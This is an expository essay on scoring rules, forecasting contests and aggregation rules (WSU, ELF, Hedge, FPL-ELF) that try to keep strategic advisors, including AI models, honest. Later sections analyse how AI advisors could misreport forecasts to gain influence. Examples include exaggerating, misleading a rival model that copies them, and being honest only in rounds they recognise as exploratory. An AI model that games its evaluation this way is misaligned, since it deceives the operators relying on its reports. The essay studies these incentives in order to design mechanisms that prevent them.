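A forecaster can greatly improve her chance of winning by giving up very little accuracy. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and her only rival reports 0.9. If she reports honestly, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she expects 20% of the time. Reporting 0.91 raises her chance of winning to 80% and lowers her expected score by 0.012.

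Real forecasters may care about both the score and the ranking. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models two forecasters who earn a proper score plus a bonus for doing better than the other. In the example above, a forecaster gains by exaggerating as soon as the bonus is worth more than 0.02 points of score. Lichtendahl and Winkler find that a competitive forecaster typically exaggerates towards zero or one, which makes well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. A decision maker who corrects for the exaggeration can still be well calibrated. But the correction requires some idea of how much each forecaster wants to win, and if several beliefs would lead to the same report, as Alice's would, the decision maker cannot tell which one the forecaster holds.

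### The Kaggle basketball contest

Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organisation Battelle, won Kaggle's 2017 contest to forecast the American college basketball tournament. The contest had more than 440 competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*. In a Kaggle interview excerpted in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017), Landgraf said he had looked for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, the places that earned a prize.

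He built one model of the games and another, trained on entries from 2015, of what his competitors would submit. He then simulated the tournament and the rival entries 10,000 times. Each competitor could submit two entries, so he drew many pairs of forecasts from the range that was plausible under his first model and kept the pair that finished in the top five most often. He estimated that pair's chance of winning a prize at 25%, compared with 15% if he had submitted his average estimates.

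Some of that gain may come from submitting two different entries, which an honest forecaster would have no reason to do. Both percentages also come from his own simulations, and one win cannot confirm them. The simulations predicted fewer strong entries than the 2017 contest attracted, although they got the fifth-place score about right. Still, the interview shows that a skilled forecaster spent his effort on modelling rivals and submitted something other than his best estimates.

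Arfa (2015), whose team had come 79th out of 341 in that year's contest, similarly advised entrants in a set of slides to "gamble more" by changing the predictions for a few games by hand. He noted that most of the top teams had done this, as had most of the bottom teams. Because only the top teams win prizes, gambling can help an entrant even though it also makes a very low rank more likely.

### Whether more events restore honesty

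*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) proves that exaggeration can still help a forecaster win however many events a contest has. Organisers commonly believe that it stops helping once there are enough events for luck to even out, a belief the paper calls folklore. In the paper's counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probabilities, while the rivals know nothing and believe that every event has a probability of 0.5.

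Suppose there are 100 independent events, each with a probability of 0.4. If everyone is honest, the informed forecaster wins outright when 44 or fewer of the events happen, which has an 82% chance. If she reports 0.45 instead, she wins when 47 or fewer happen, which has a 94% chance. Misreporting lowers her expected score but also makes it vary less, and lower variance helps a forecaster who is already ahead. The leader's best misreport is therefore towards the middle.

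The incentive to misreport can be very weak, though. With 32 events and true probabilities of 0.1, Monroe and colleagues' theorem implies that reporting 0.3 beats any nearly honest report when the rivals are nearly honest. But an honest forecaster in that position would lose fewer than one contest in a thousand.

Forecasters who are behind want more variance. Suppose one forecaster knows that an event has a probability of 0.3 and her only rival does not. If both report honestly, the rival wins 30% of the time. In equilibrium, the informed forecaster reports 0 and the rival tosses a coin between 0 and 1, which raises his chance of winning to 40%.

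Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters who are close in skill, and uncertain enough about each other's reports and the outcomes, will both be roughly honest. The researchers expect exaggeration to return when there are several strong rivals, because each has to beat the best of the others. As examples of winners who reported extreme probabilities, they cite Landgraf's contest and one with 508 entrants and 71 questions, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023). They suggest that organisers reveal less of the standings during a contest, since entrants who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most reason to misreport.

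### Why a fixed rule cannot be strictly truthful

A contest is deterministic if the same reports and outcomes always produce the same winner. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest on yes-or-no events is strictly truthful. Suppose there is one event and the rivals' reports are fixed. A report can then win always, never, only if the event happens, or only if it does not. Since there are only four possibilities, at least two of any five reports must win in exactly the same circumstances, and an advisor whose belief matches one of them loses nothing by stating the other. With m events, there are 2^m possible outcomes and 2^(2^m) sets of outcomes in which a report might win. That number is still finite, while the number of possible reports is infinite, so some reports must again win in exactly the same circumstances.

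The theorem shows that an advisor can tell some lies without reducing its expected reward, which is weaker than showing that lying increases it. A contest that always gave the prize to the same advisor would be deterministic and give nobody a reason to lie, but it would be useless. The highest-score rule does reward lying, as the earlier examples show.

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *WOMAC* that the underlying problem is noise in outcomes. A forecaster who says 0.06 when the true probability is 0.05 has done well, but scores poorly if the event happens. They prove that, under fairly broad assumptions, honesty would be an equilibrium if a contest could score reports against the true probabilities. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which concerns yes-or-no outcomes and requires honesty to be strictly best whatever the other forecasters do.

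Since nobody knows the true probabilities, WOMAC scores each forecaster against an average of the other forecasters who have been most accurate. Srinivasan and colleagues tested it on 1,683 people who had answered the same 50 questions. WOMAC scores on one set of questions predicted people's accuracy on other questions better than ordinary scores did. The researchers have no proof that WOMAC is truthful, and recorded forecasts cannot show whether it makes entrants more honest, just as the NFL data could not show this for WSU.

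### The ELF lottery

Exact truthfulness therefore requires some randomness. A lottery that gives each entrant a chance of winning equal to its share of the total score does not make honesty optimal, for the same reason that division fails in multiplicative weights. In Witkowski and colleagues' example, a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.5 and her rival reports 1. Her chance of winning is 0.71 if she reports honestly and 0.74 if she reports 0.8.

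Their alternative, the Event Lotteries Forecasting mechanism or ELF, subtracts instead. It borrows the idea from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who compared each forecaster's payment with the average payment to the others. If there are n entrants and entrant i has a score R_i between 0 and 1, its chance of winning is

f_i = 1/n + (1/n) × (R_i − average score of the other entrants)

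With Alice, Bob and Charlie, the chances if the event happens are

- Alice: 1/3 + 1/3 × (0.75 − 0.59) = 0.387
- Bob: 1/3 + 1/3 × (0.99 − 0.47) = 0.507
- Charlie: 1/3 + 1/3 × (0.19 − 0.87) = 0.107

If the event does not happen, Bob and Charlie swap places. Alice's chance of winning is 0.387 either way, while each rival averages 0.307. If she reported 1, her chance would be 0.470 if the event happened and 0.137 if it did not, an average of 0.303. This bluff gave her an even chance under the highest-score rule, but here it reduces her chance by more than a fifth.

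ELF, like WSU, is truthful because it multiplies an entrant's own proper score by the same factor whatever happens. In ELF, that factor is 1/n. Risk aversion makes no difference, because with a single prize even a cautious entrant wants the highest probability of winning.

ELF is also truthful for an entrant who thinks that the others know something she does not. Some rules that are truthful when the others' reports are fixed are not truthful in this case. Witkowski and colleagues examine one from the family that Lambert and colleagues proposed in 2008, in which the stakes depend on what other entrants report. In their example, an expert who thinks an event has a 0.8 probability faces three less reliable rivals. The rivals tend to report higher probabilities when the event will happen, so the expert's score counts for more in that case, and she does best by reporting 0.843 rather than 0.8.

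ELF's drawback is that it picks the winner almost at random. With n entrants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 wins at most 2% of the time. Averaging the chances over many events does not raise this limit. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one event, ELF does at least as well as any other truthful rule that treats entrants alike, varies smoothly with their reports and always favours the more accurate one.

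### One lottery for each event

With many events, the organiser can hold a separate ELF lottery for each, give the winner of each lottery a point, and award the prize to whoever has the most points. Witkowski and colleagues call this I-ELF, for "independent-event" ELF. A better forecaster is slightly more likely to win each point, and so is almost certain to win the prize if there are enough independent events.

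I-ELF is truthful only if entrants regard the events as unrelated. Learning how one event turned out, or what rivals reported about it, must not change an entrant's beliefs about the outcome of another event or the reports on it. Elections in neighbouring states would violate this condition, since a party that does unexpectedly well in one state will probably do well in another.

Suppose that three events either all happen or all fail to happen. One forecaster believes that the probability of their happening is 0.5, and her only rival reports 1 for each. If she reports honestly and the events happen, she has a 37.5% chance of each point and a 32% chance of winning at least two. If they don't happen, her chances are 87.5% and 96%. A better score raises her chance of winning by more when the events happen, because when they don't, she is almost certain to win anyway. Reporting 0.61 on all three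 therefore raises her overall chance of winning from 63.7% to 64.8%. Averaging the ELF chances over the events would keep her honest even here, but it would limit each forecaster's chance of winning to at most 2/n.

Correlation also reduces how much anyone can learn from a contest. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) describes a long series of events that all share one probability, which is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4. A forecaster who cannot know which it is should report 1/2 every time. If one rival always reports 1/4 and another always reports 3/4, she will almost certainly lose to one of them, however long the series. If events instead come in separate blocks of ten identical copies, each block provides only as much information as a single event.

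### How many events each rule needs

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, which calls I-ELF simply ELF, calculates how many independent events are enough to find a good forecaster. It measures a forecaster's error by the average squared gap between its beliefs and the true probabilities. A contest succeeds if the winner's error is within ε of the best entrant's, and it may fail with probability δ. The following numbers of events are sufficient:

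- highest score, if everyone is honest: 2·ln(n/δ) / ε²
- I-ELF: 5(n − 1)·ln(4(n − 1)/δ) / ε²

The table gives the results for a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure chance of 0.05.

| Contestants | Highest score, honest reports | I-ELF |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,060 | 29,600 |
| 100 | 1,520 | 444,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,980 | 5,640,000 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and a contest might succeed with far fewer events. Witkowski and colleagues' original proof guaranteed success for 100 contestants only after 17.6 million events. However, a tolerance of 0.1 is loose. Even if the best contestant knows every probability exactly, the winner could be wrong by 0.3 on every event. A tolerance of 0.01 would multiply every figure in the table by 100.

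Better proofs cannot remove the dependence on n. *Efficient Competitions* considers one forecaster who is always certain and right, competing against n − 1 who are always certain and wrong. The highest-score rule picks out the perfect forecaster after one event. Under I-ELF, the perfect forecaster gets each point with probability 2/n, and each of the others gets it with probability just under 1/n. When n is large, one of the many rivals is likely to be lucky enough to stay level for a long time, so I-ELF needs more than (n/4)·ln n events. For 100 contestants, the formula gives only 115, but a rough calculation suggests that the perfect forecaster would need between 2,000 and 3,000 events for a 95% chance of finishing first.

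The paper extends this lower bound to a class of truthful rules that treat entrants alike and award one point per event. Smoother selection rules avoid the extra factor of n, but the reports they elicit are only close to honest.

Real contests have far fewer events than any of these guarantees require. The paper counts the 2017 basketball contest, which had 442 forecasters, as equivalent to 2,278 events, the number of possible pairings among 68 teams. But a knockout tournament of 68 teams has only 67 games, so most of the forecasts were for games that were never played. I-ELF's guarantee for 442 forecasters would require 2.3 million events, and even the highest-score rule with honest entrants would require about 1,800.

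Srinivasan and colleagues know of no meaningful competition that has used ELF, and they attribute this partly to its lottery, since entrants and sponsors want the top score to win. Someone choosing among AI models in private has less need to satisfy spectators, and may have hundreds of thousands of labelled test questions. Real events take too long to resolve for a forecasting competition to collect that many, so an organiser who needs an answer this year has to give up either exact truthfulness or confidence in the winner.

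### When exaggeration improves the average

Competition can improve the combined forecast, which an organiser may care about more than who wins. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013), in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, study a prize for the closest estimate of an unknown quantity. Each forecaster has some shared and some private information. Competing forecasters exaggerate their private information, and the average of their estimates is more accurate than the average of honest estimates.

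This happens because a plain average gives the shared information too much weight. Suppose nine forecasters see the same public estimate of a quantity, and each also has a private estimate. The ten estimates have independent errors, each with a mean squared error of 1. An honest forecaster weights her two estimates equally. The average of the nine honest forecasts then has a mean squared error of 0.278, of which 0.25 comes from the public estimate and does not shrink as more forecasters join. If every forecaster instead gives her private estimate a weight of 0.7, the error of each forecast rises from 0.50 to 0.58, but the error of the average falls to 0.144.

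Witkowski and colleagues reply that a simple average is the wrong benchmark. More sophisticated methods consistently beat it in practice, for example by averaging honest probabilities and then pushing the result towards 0 or 1. Whoever combines the forecasts can thus do the exaggerating and choose how much to exaggerate. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) also found that prediction-market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of people's forecasts in a geopolitical tournament with more than 2,400 participants and 261 events.

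The strength of this reply depends on what information the aggregator has. In the example with nine forecasters, an aggregator that has the public estimate can subtract its influence from the honest forecasts and reach an error of 0.1, the lowest possible. Without that estimate, the aggregator cannot separate the public part of the forecasts from the private parts, and would get a better answer from forecasters who exaggerate than from honest ones.

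## Advisors who plan several rounds ahead

When a firm consults the same advisors every week, each report affects an advisor's chance of being heard in every later week, so advisors have a reason to look beyond the next round. At best, the weighting rules described so far make honest reporting optimal for an advisor that looks only one round ahead. Later work has taken two approaches to advisors with longer horizons. One limits how far a report can stray from the advisor's belief. The other removes the incentive to misreport, but the aggregator then takes longer to learn which advisors are good.

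### Why WSU fails over two rounds

Freeman and colleagues use a two-round counterexample in the appendix to their paper to show that WSU is not truthful for forward-looking advisors. It fails because weight compounds across rounds.

Two advisors start with equal weights, and η = 0.5. In the first round the rival reports 0, while the advisor believes that the event has a probability of 0.5. In the second round the advisor will know the outcome and the rival will be completely wrong. If the advisor enters the second round with weight w, WSU raises it to

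w + 0.5 × w(1 − w)

The increase is largest when w is one half and shrinks as w approaches one, because the rival then has little weight left to lose. Differentiating shows that a small amount of extra weight after the first round becomes 1.5 − w times as much extra weight at the end.

An honest advisor enters the second round with a weight of 0.594 if the first event happens and 0.469 if it does not. Extra weight is therefore worth more if the event does not happen (1.031) than if it does (0.906), so the advisor reports a probability of 0.47 instead of 0.5. This lowers its expected weight after one round by about 0.0001 but raises its expected weight after two rounds by about the same amount.

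Under WSU, an advisor that cares only about its weight in the next round does best by reporting honestly, because each unit of loss lowers that weight by the same amount whatever the outcome. If the advisor plans two rounds ahead, the effect of each unit of loss also depends on how much weight it can gain in the second round per unit it already holds, and this varies with the first outcome.

The bias changes with the advisor's expectations. If it thinks the rival will know the second outcome while its own belief stays at 0.5, its best first report is 0.508. To correct for the bias, an aggregator would have to know what each advisor expects of later rounds.

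### Follow the Regularized Leader

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* gave the first regret guarantee for forward-looking advisors. It uses a standard family of learning rules called Follow the Regularized Leader, or FTRL. An aggregator that simply followed the leader would give all the weight to the advisor with the highest total score, so a tiny change in one report could move all of it. FTRL makes the weights less sensitive by choosing them to maximise

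η × Σ w_i·S_i − R(w)

Here S_i is advisor i's total score so far, and R is the regulariser, a convex function that penalises uneven weights. With R(w) = Σ w_i·ln w_i, setting the derivative to zero gives weights proportional to exp(ηS_i). This rule is Hedge, which the paper calls Multiplicative Weights. If two advisors have total scores of 60 and 58 and η = 0.1, their weights are 0.55 and 0.45.

Hedge is not truthful even for the next round, but it distorts reports only slightly when η is small. A report is strictly dominated if some other report gives the advisor a strictly higher expected chance of selection whatever its rivals report. The paper calls a rule γ-approximately truthful if every report more than γ from the advisor's belief is strictly dominated and at least one report is not strictly dominated. Hedge meets this definition with γ = 4η if η is below 1/4.

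The proof considers a single round, with all the other reports and outcomes fixed. As with multiplicative weights, the advisor's best reported odds equal its believed odds multiplied by the ratio of what extra score is worth in the two outcomes. One outcome can change each advisor's total score by at most 1, so the ratio stays between exp(−3η) and exp(3η), and the best report lies within 4η of the belief. This bound holds for every combination of outcomes in the other rounds, so it also holds on average. It applies to selection in any later round because Hedge's weights depend only on total scores, and points count equally whichever round they were earned in.

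The bound is conservative. With η = 0.1, it permits a misreport of 0.4. But if an advisor with very little weight believes an event has a probability of 0.5 while all its rivals report 1, its best report for the next round is 0.474, a distortion of only 0.026.

### Why a small gain from lying is not enough

A more common definition of approximate truthfulness requires only that an advisor gains little by lying. *Efficient Competitions* points out that an aggregator can make any rule meet this definition by mixing the rule with a uniform lottery.

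Suppose an organiser picks the winner from Alice, Bob and Charlie uniformly at random 99% of the time and uses the highest-score rule the other 1%. Alice's bluff now raises her chance of winning by half a percentage point, from 33% to 33.5%, instead of by 50 percentage points. Her best report is still above 0.9 or below 0.1, although she believes 0.5, so the organiser learns as little from it as before.

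Limiting the distance between report and belief avoids this problem, and it is also what a regret bound needs. If a report is within γ of the belief, its squared error is within 2γ of the belief's squared error. Hedge's regret against reports is at most 2ηT + (ln N)/η, where N is the number of advisors. Replacing reports with beliefs adds at most 2 × 4η per round, which gives

regret against beliefs ≤ 10ηT + (ln N)/η

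The best step size is η = √(ln N / 10T), and regret is then at most 2√(10·T·ln N).

With 10 advisors and 10,000 rounds, η is 0.0048, every undominated report is within 0.019 of the advisor's belief, and regret is at most 960, or 0.096 per round. The regret bound is too loose to be useful over a short run. With five forecasters and 267 football games, it allows regret of 0.49 per game, about three times WSU's bound, which is already loose.

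The same rule can pick the winner of a contest. With n contestants, it needs at most 200·ln(2n/δ)/ε² independent events to find an advisor within ε of the best, with a failure chance of δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 120,000 events for 10 contestants, four times I-ELF's figure. It is lower than I-ELF's figure for 100 contestants (166,000 compared with 444,000) and for 1,000 (212,000 compared with 5.6 million). These figures assume a step size that keeps undominated reports within 0.01 of belief.

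An operator might still choose a smaller step size η than the theory recommends. An advisor that can gain anything by strategising may spend effort modelling its rivals, as Landgraf did in the basketball contest, instead of improving its forecasts. A smaller η reduces the reward for strategising but makes finding a good advisor slower. *Efficient Competitions* leaves open how small η must be before advisors stop strategising.

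The guarantee assumes only that advisors avoid dominated reports, which is weaker than assuming they have reached an equilibrium. But it covers only advisors that respond to the incentive. A model that exaggerates out of habit will keep doing so under any step size.

### From ELF-X to FPL-ELF

Exact truthfulness needs a different construction. Freeman and colleagues observed that an aggregator can turn any one-off contest into a rule for repeated advice by running the contest on all past rounds before each new round and following the winner. They applied this to a slightly modified I-ELF, the contest that awards points by a separate lottery for each event, and called the result ELF-X. They had no proof that its regret per round shrinks to zero.

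Komiyama and colleagues supplied one in February 2025 for a close relative, FPL-ELF. The initials stand for "follow the perturbed leader", the method described earlier for choosing panels. In FPL-ELF the noise comes from the lotteries. Before each round, the aggregator does the following:

1. For every past round, it draws one advisor at random as the candidate, with each advisor equally likely.
2. It gives the candidate a penalty point with probability 1/2 + ℓ/4, where ℓ is the candidate's loss in that past round. Nobody else can receive a point for that round.
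3. It adds up the points and selects the advisor with the fewest, breaking ties at random.
4. Once the new outcome is known, it discards all the points and draws them again for the next selection.

With ten advisors, a perfect one receives a point for 5% of past rounds on average, and one that is always completely wrong receives a point for 7.5%. This gap is small, so the aggregator needs many rounds to detect it. For two advisors with average losses of 0.20 and 0.25, a rough calculation suggests that FPL-ELF would select the better one 60% of the time after 1,000 rounds and would need about 38,500 rounds to reach 95%. Hedge, with the step size given above for 1,000 rounds, would also give the better advisor 60% of the weight at the end. So with only two advisors, the aggregator loses little by requiring exact truthfulness. With 100 advisors, FPL-ELF needs 50 times as many rounds to tell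 the same two apart by their points, because it draws each of them as the candidate for only 1% of past rounds instead of half.

The proof of truthfulness looks at one report and one later selection. For the round in question, the penalty point may go to the advisor, to a rival or to nobody. The advisor's report has no effect on the rivals' chances of a point. It only moves probability between "the advisor gets a point" and "nobody does". The advisor's chance of selection is therefore

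constant − D × (1/N) × (1/2 + expected loss/4)

where D is the probability that this single point would cost it the selection. D depends on the points from all the other rounds, but, if the advisor regards rounds as independent, it does not depend on how this round turns out. The advisor then maximises its chance of selection by minimising its expected loss, which means stating its belief. The argument works for any later round, and so for any mixture of later rounds that the advisor might care about. Under WSU the corresponding factor varied with the outcome, which is why the two-round example failed.

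Drawing only one candidate per round is essential for truthfulness. An aggregator would learn faster if it gave every advisor its own chance of a point in every round, but Komiyama and colleagues prove that advisors would then not always report truthfully. Suppose there are two advisors and two rounds. One advisor believes the first event has a probability of 0.5, while its rival reports 1. It expects the rival to be exactly right in the second round, when it will itself be unsure. With squared error, this advisor's best first report is about 0.495 rather than 0.5. Because the same outcome affects both advisors' chances of a point, the advisor has a slight incentive to do well when its rival does badly. With a single candidate, only one of the two losses can matter in a given round, so this incentive disappears.

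Komiyama and colleagues also found that regret is easier to control with penalty points than with reward points. If the aggregator kept old points instead of redrawing them, a leader under penalty points could lose its place only in a round when it was the candidate, which happens once in N rounds. Under reward points, a rival could overtake the leader in almost any round. Their regret proof counts these changes of leader.

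### Why the aggregator redraws the points

If the aggregator kept the old points, an advisor could fall too far behind to recover. Suppose an advisor has ten more points than the leader and five rounds remain. The leader can collect at most five more points, so the advisor cannot be selected again, and D is zero. Lying and honesty would then serve it equally well, but strict truthfulness requires honesty to be the only best report.

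When the aggregator redraws every point, the advisor's past losses carry over but its past luck does not. The new points could always leave the advisor level with the leader, so any round may be decisive, whatever the history. In a given round, each advisor's probability of being selected is the same as if the aggregator had kept the old points, so redrawing does not increase expected regret. However, the selected advisor changes more often. With two equally good advisors, the selection would switch about half the time, which could annoy people acting on the advice.

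The incentive to report honestly is strict, but it can be very weak. With two equally good advisors and 10,000 past rounds, a report that is off by 0.1 lowers an advisor's chance of selection in the next round by about 7 in a million. Hedge, with its recommended step size, provides almost exactly the same incentive. The incentive is stronger for an advisor that looks further ahead. If it cares about all 10,000 later selections and misreports by 0.1 in the first round, it loses about 0.13 expected selections, out of the 5,000 or so it would otherwise receive. A modest side benefit, such as a client who pays more for confident advice, could outweigh either loss.

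### The price of exact truthfulness

With N advisors and T ≥ N rounds, FPL-ELF has regret of at most order √(TN)·ln T. If advisors were honest regardless of incentives, the best achievable order for general losses would be √(T·ln N). The table compares these two rates for ten advisors, along with the corresponding rates when the aggregator hears only from the advisor it selects. All unknown constants are set to 1, so the table shows how the rates grow but does not predict actual losses.

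| Setting | Rate | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heard, honest advisors | √(T·ln N) | 152 | 1,520 |
| All heard, FPL-ELF | √(TN)·ln T | 2,910 | 43,700 |
| One heard, honest advisors | √(TN) | 316 | 3,160 |
| One heard, FPL-ELF-ε | T^(2/3)·N^(1/3)·ln T | 9,210 | 298,000 |

An aggregator that ignored its advisors and always forecast 0.5 would lose 2,500 in total over 10,000 rounds. FPL-ELF's rate exceeds that figure, so it gives no useful guarantee over 10,000 rounds. After a million rounds, the rate amounts to 0.044 per round, which is a useful guarantee but still about 29 times the honest rate.

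Much of the gap comes from the factor ln T, which Komiyama and colleagues believe is a weakness of their proof rather than of the rule. Without it, FPL-ELF's figure for 10,000 rounds would be 316, about twice the honest rate. The factor √N is more likely to come from the rule itself, because FPL-ELF uses only the candidate's loss from each round and so learns about N advisors roughly as fast as an aggregator that hears from one at a time. The researchers conjecture that every exactly truthful rule for forward-looking advisors must have regret of at least the order of √(TN), but as of February 2025 they had not proved it.

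If the conjecture is right, approximate truthfulness will always allow lower regret than exact truthfulness when there are many advisors. Hedge's regret against beliefs grows with √(ln N), where N is the number of advisors. Going from 10 advisors to 1,000 multiplies Hedge's regret bound by 1.7 and FPL-ELF's by 10. An ensemble of a few models could use either rule, but a marketplace with thousands of agents would learn very slowly under FPL-ELF.

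Komiyama and colleagues extend FPL-ELF to events with more than two outcomes without changing the method, as long as the proper loss stays between 0 and 1. *Efficient Competitions* proves its results only for yes-or-no events and leaves the general case open.

### When the aggregator hears only one advisor

FPL-ELF-ε adapts the rule to an aggregator that gets one report per round. In each round, the aggregator explores with probability ε by consulting an advisor chosen uniformly at random, who becomes the candidate for that round. Otherwise, it redraws the penalty points from past exploratory rounds and consults the advisor with the fewest. The recommended ε for N advisors and T rounds is (N/T)^(1/3). For ten advisors and 10,000 rounds, this is 0.1, so the aggregator explores about 1,000 times and consults each advisor about 100 times in those rounds.

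This was the first rule for the one-report setting to guarantee vanishing average regret with forward-looking advisors. But with ten advisors and the constant set to 1, the guaranteed average regret falls below 0.1 per round only after more than 50 million rounds. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no truthful rule can improve on T^(2/3) in this setting, although rules for myopic advisors can.

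Reports in ordinary rounds have no effect on later selection, so the rule is truthful only if an advisor cannot tell whether the current round is exploratory. Learning afterwards which rounds were exploratory does no harm. Even an advisor that cannot identify the current round can work out that, if the aggregator selects it in 90% of ordinary rounds, only about one in 80 of its consultations will affect later selection. A model that could recognise exploratory requests, perhaps because they arrived through a different system, would have no reason to be honest in ordinary rounds.

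If the aggregator consults both its selected advisor and one chosen uniformly at random, whose advice it scores but does not follow, the regret returns to the order of √(TN)·ln T. In the table, regret would fall from 9,210 to 2,910 for 10,000 rounds and from 298,000 to 43,700 for a million. An operator who pays a fixed price per call would spend twice as much, but the extra expense may be small compared with the losses from acting on bad advice.

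Money can also replace influence as the incentive. In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025), a principal pays agents for their reports and learns over time to do so at lower cost. The method keeps agents truthful with high probability, and its regret is on the order of N√T, up to logarithmic factors. The paper warns that an error in the payment rule can cause agents to lie or stop making an effort while the principal is still learning, which corrupts the data used to set later payments. An aggregator that rewards advisors with influence faces a similar risk if the early reports it receives are dishonest. Payments would not remove an advisor's interest in being selected, so they would have to be large enough to outweigh it.

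### What the proofs assume about beliefs

AI advisors often share training data and tend to be wrong about the same events, which matters when an advisor has to guess what its rivals will report. *Efficient Competitions* assumes that beliefs are immutable, meaning that an advisor would not change its forecast if it saw the others' reports. An AI model that thinks a rival has better data would violate this assumption and might gain by misreporting, like the expert with three less reliable rivals in the example from Witkowski and colleagues.

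FPL-ELF allows advisors a wider range of beliefs. Within a round, an advisor may believe that its rivals' reports are related to the outcome in any way, so shared data and better-informed rivals cause no difficulty. But it must regard different rounds as unrelated, so that nothing that happens in one round, including how well a rival does, changes its expectations about another. Komiyama and colleagues call this condition belief independence and explain with a counterexample why they need it.

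In a numerical version, an advisor believes that an event has a probability of 0.5. Its only rival has just installed a new model and reports 1. If the event happens, the advisor will conclude that the new model works and that the rival will be certain and right in every later round. If it does not, the advisor expects both of them to know nothing and report 0.5 from then on. The contest will be close only in the second case, so one penalty point is most likely to affect the selection in that case. The advisor's best report under FPL-ELF is about 0.29 for a selection 1,000 rounds later and practically 0 for one 10,000 rounds later.

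These distortions are far larger than those in the WSU example, even though the rule is exactly truthful when its assumptions hold. They also grow with the advisor's horizon, because a better rival's lead becomes more secure over time.

Belief independence is a demanding assumption because an aggregator uses track records to infer from early rounds who will do well later, and an advisor that makes the same inference about its rivals violates it. An advisor can satisfy the assumption if it already knows how good each rival is, but not if it expects to find out. Whenever a developer releases a new version of a model, advisors will be unsure how good it is, so one week's results will be evidence about every later week.

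Events can also be related. For example, a dockworkers' strike may close a port for several weeks in a row. Frongillo and colleagues study FTRL in contests where each event may be strongly correlated with up to b others. They show that FTRL can still find a nearly best forecaster, but the number of events their guarantee requires grows with b², so correlation with ten other events could multiply that number by about a hundred.

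Retraining causes a separate problem. Komiyama and colleagues assume that all beliefs and outcomes are fixed before the first round, although advisors need not know them yet. A model that learns from the work it receives violates this assumption, because its later beliefs depend on how often the aggregator selected it. Regret is then a poor measure of success, because it compares the aggregator with the best advisor given the beliefs advisors actually had. It doesn't count how good a rarely selected model might have become with more work.

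An advisor may also influence its rivals' beliefs. Suppose it knows that a port will close with probability 0.9 in each of the next eleven weeks, and that a rival will copy its first report for the remaining ten. If it reports 0.6 in the first week, its own expected squared error rises by 0.09, while the rival's rises by 0.09 in each of the next ten weeks, or 0.9 in all. An advisor that cares about its final weight has good reason to mislead the rival, and no rule that compares the two on accuracy can make the honest report attractive. *Efficient Competitions* likewise leaves out advisors whose later reports respond to what others said earlier, though it conjectures that its results extend to them.

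Operators can prevent some of this. If they withhold each advisor's reports from its rivals until a scoring period ends, advisors cannot copy or mislead each other during it. If they also freeze each model's version for that period, beliefs cannot shift with selection. But advisors would still be uncertain how good their rivals are, and that uncertainty is enough to break belief independence.

An operator who trains the advisors can instead shorten their planning horizon. If the training reward depends only on a model's weight in the next round, WSU is exactly truthful and has the lower regret that rules for myopic advisors achieve. But this works only if nothing else rewards influence in later rounds. If the operator keeps only the models with the most weight at the end of each year, the remaining models will be those whose reports happened to raise their year-end weight, even though the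 training reward covered only one round.

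## Advisors judged on how able they seem

Weighting rules and contests fix in advance how reports and outcomes determine an advisor's reward. People who choose experts often have no such formula. An investor who has followed an analyst for a year uses whatever evidence she has to judge whether the analyst knows anything. Economists call advice given to such a judge reputational cheap talk. The report affects the advisor's reward only through what the judge infers from it. The advisor's reputation is the probability the judge assigns to her being able.

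*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that a judge who rates advisors using all the evidence, rather than a formula, usually still cannot get fully honest reports from them.

### An advisor with an unlikely signal

Suppose an event has two possible outcomes, and everyone agrees at the start that one of them has a probability of 0.8. Each advisor gets a private signal about the outcome. Half of all advisors are able, and their signal is always right. The other half get a signal that is as random as a coin toss. No advisor knows which kind she is, so she expects her signal to be right 75% of the time.

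If her signal points to the unlikely outcome, Bayes' rule gives the likely outcome a probability of

0.8 × 0.25 / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 0.57

Suppose also that the judge believes whatever advisors say about their signals. An advisor who turns out to be right then has a reputation of 2/3, because able advisors are always right and unable ones are right half the time. One who turns out to be wrong has a reputation of zero. The table gives the reputation an advisor can expect from each report.

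| Her signal | Her belief in the likely outcome | If she reports the likely outcome | If she reports the unlikely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely outcome | 0.92 | 0.615 | 0.051 |
| Unlikely outcome | 0.57 | 0.381 | 0.286 |

An advisor with the unlikely signal has a 0.286 chance of being able, because unable advisors see that signal more often than able ones do. Reporting honestly gives her an average reputation of 0.286, while lying raises it to 0.381. The lie moves her towards the consensus but overstates her confidence, since claiming the likely signal implies a belief of 0.92 when hers is 0.57.

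Ottaviani and Sørensen show that honesty is possible in this kind of example only if the prior probability lies between (1 − a)/2 and (1 + a)/2, where a is average ability, here the share of advisors who are able. The range is 0.25 to 0.75 if half of them are able, and 0.05 to 0.95 if 90% are. Outside the range, a signal is too weak to change which outcome the advisor thinks more likely, so she does best to name the one that was already more likely.

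### When the judge expects the lie

A judge who understands these incentives will stop believing reports of the likely outcome, but this makes lying more attractive. Suppose the judge thinks that half the advisors with the unlikely signal conceal it. A report of the likely outcome is then weaker evidence about the advisor's signal, so an advisor who makes that report and is wrong keeps a reputation of 0.4 instead of zero. An advisor with the unlikely signal can now expect a higher reputation from lying, 0.498, and the same 0.286 as before from honesty.

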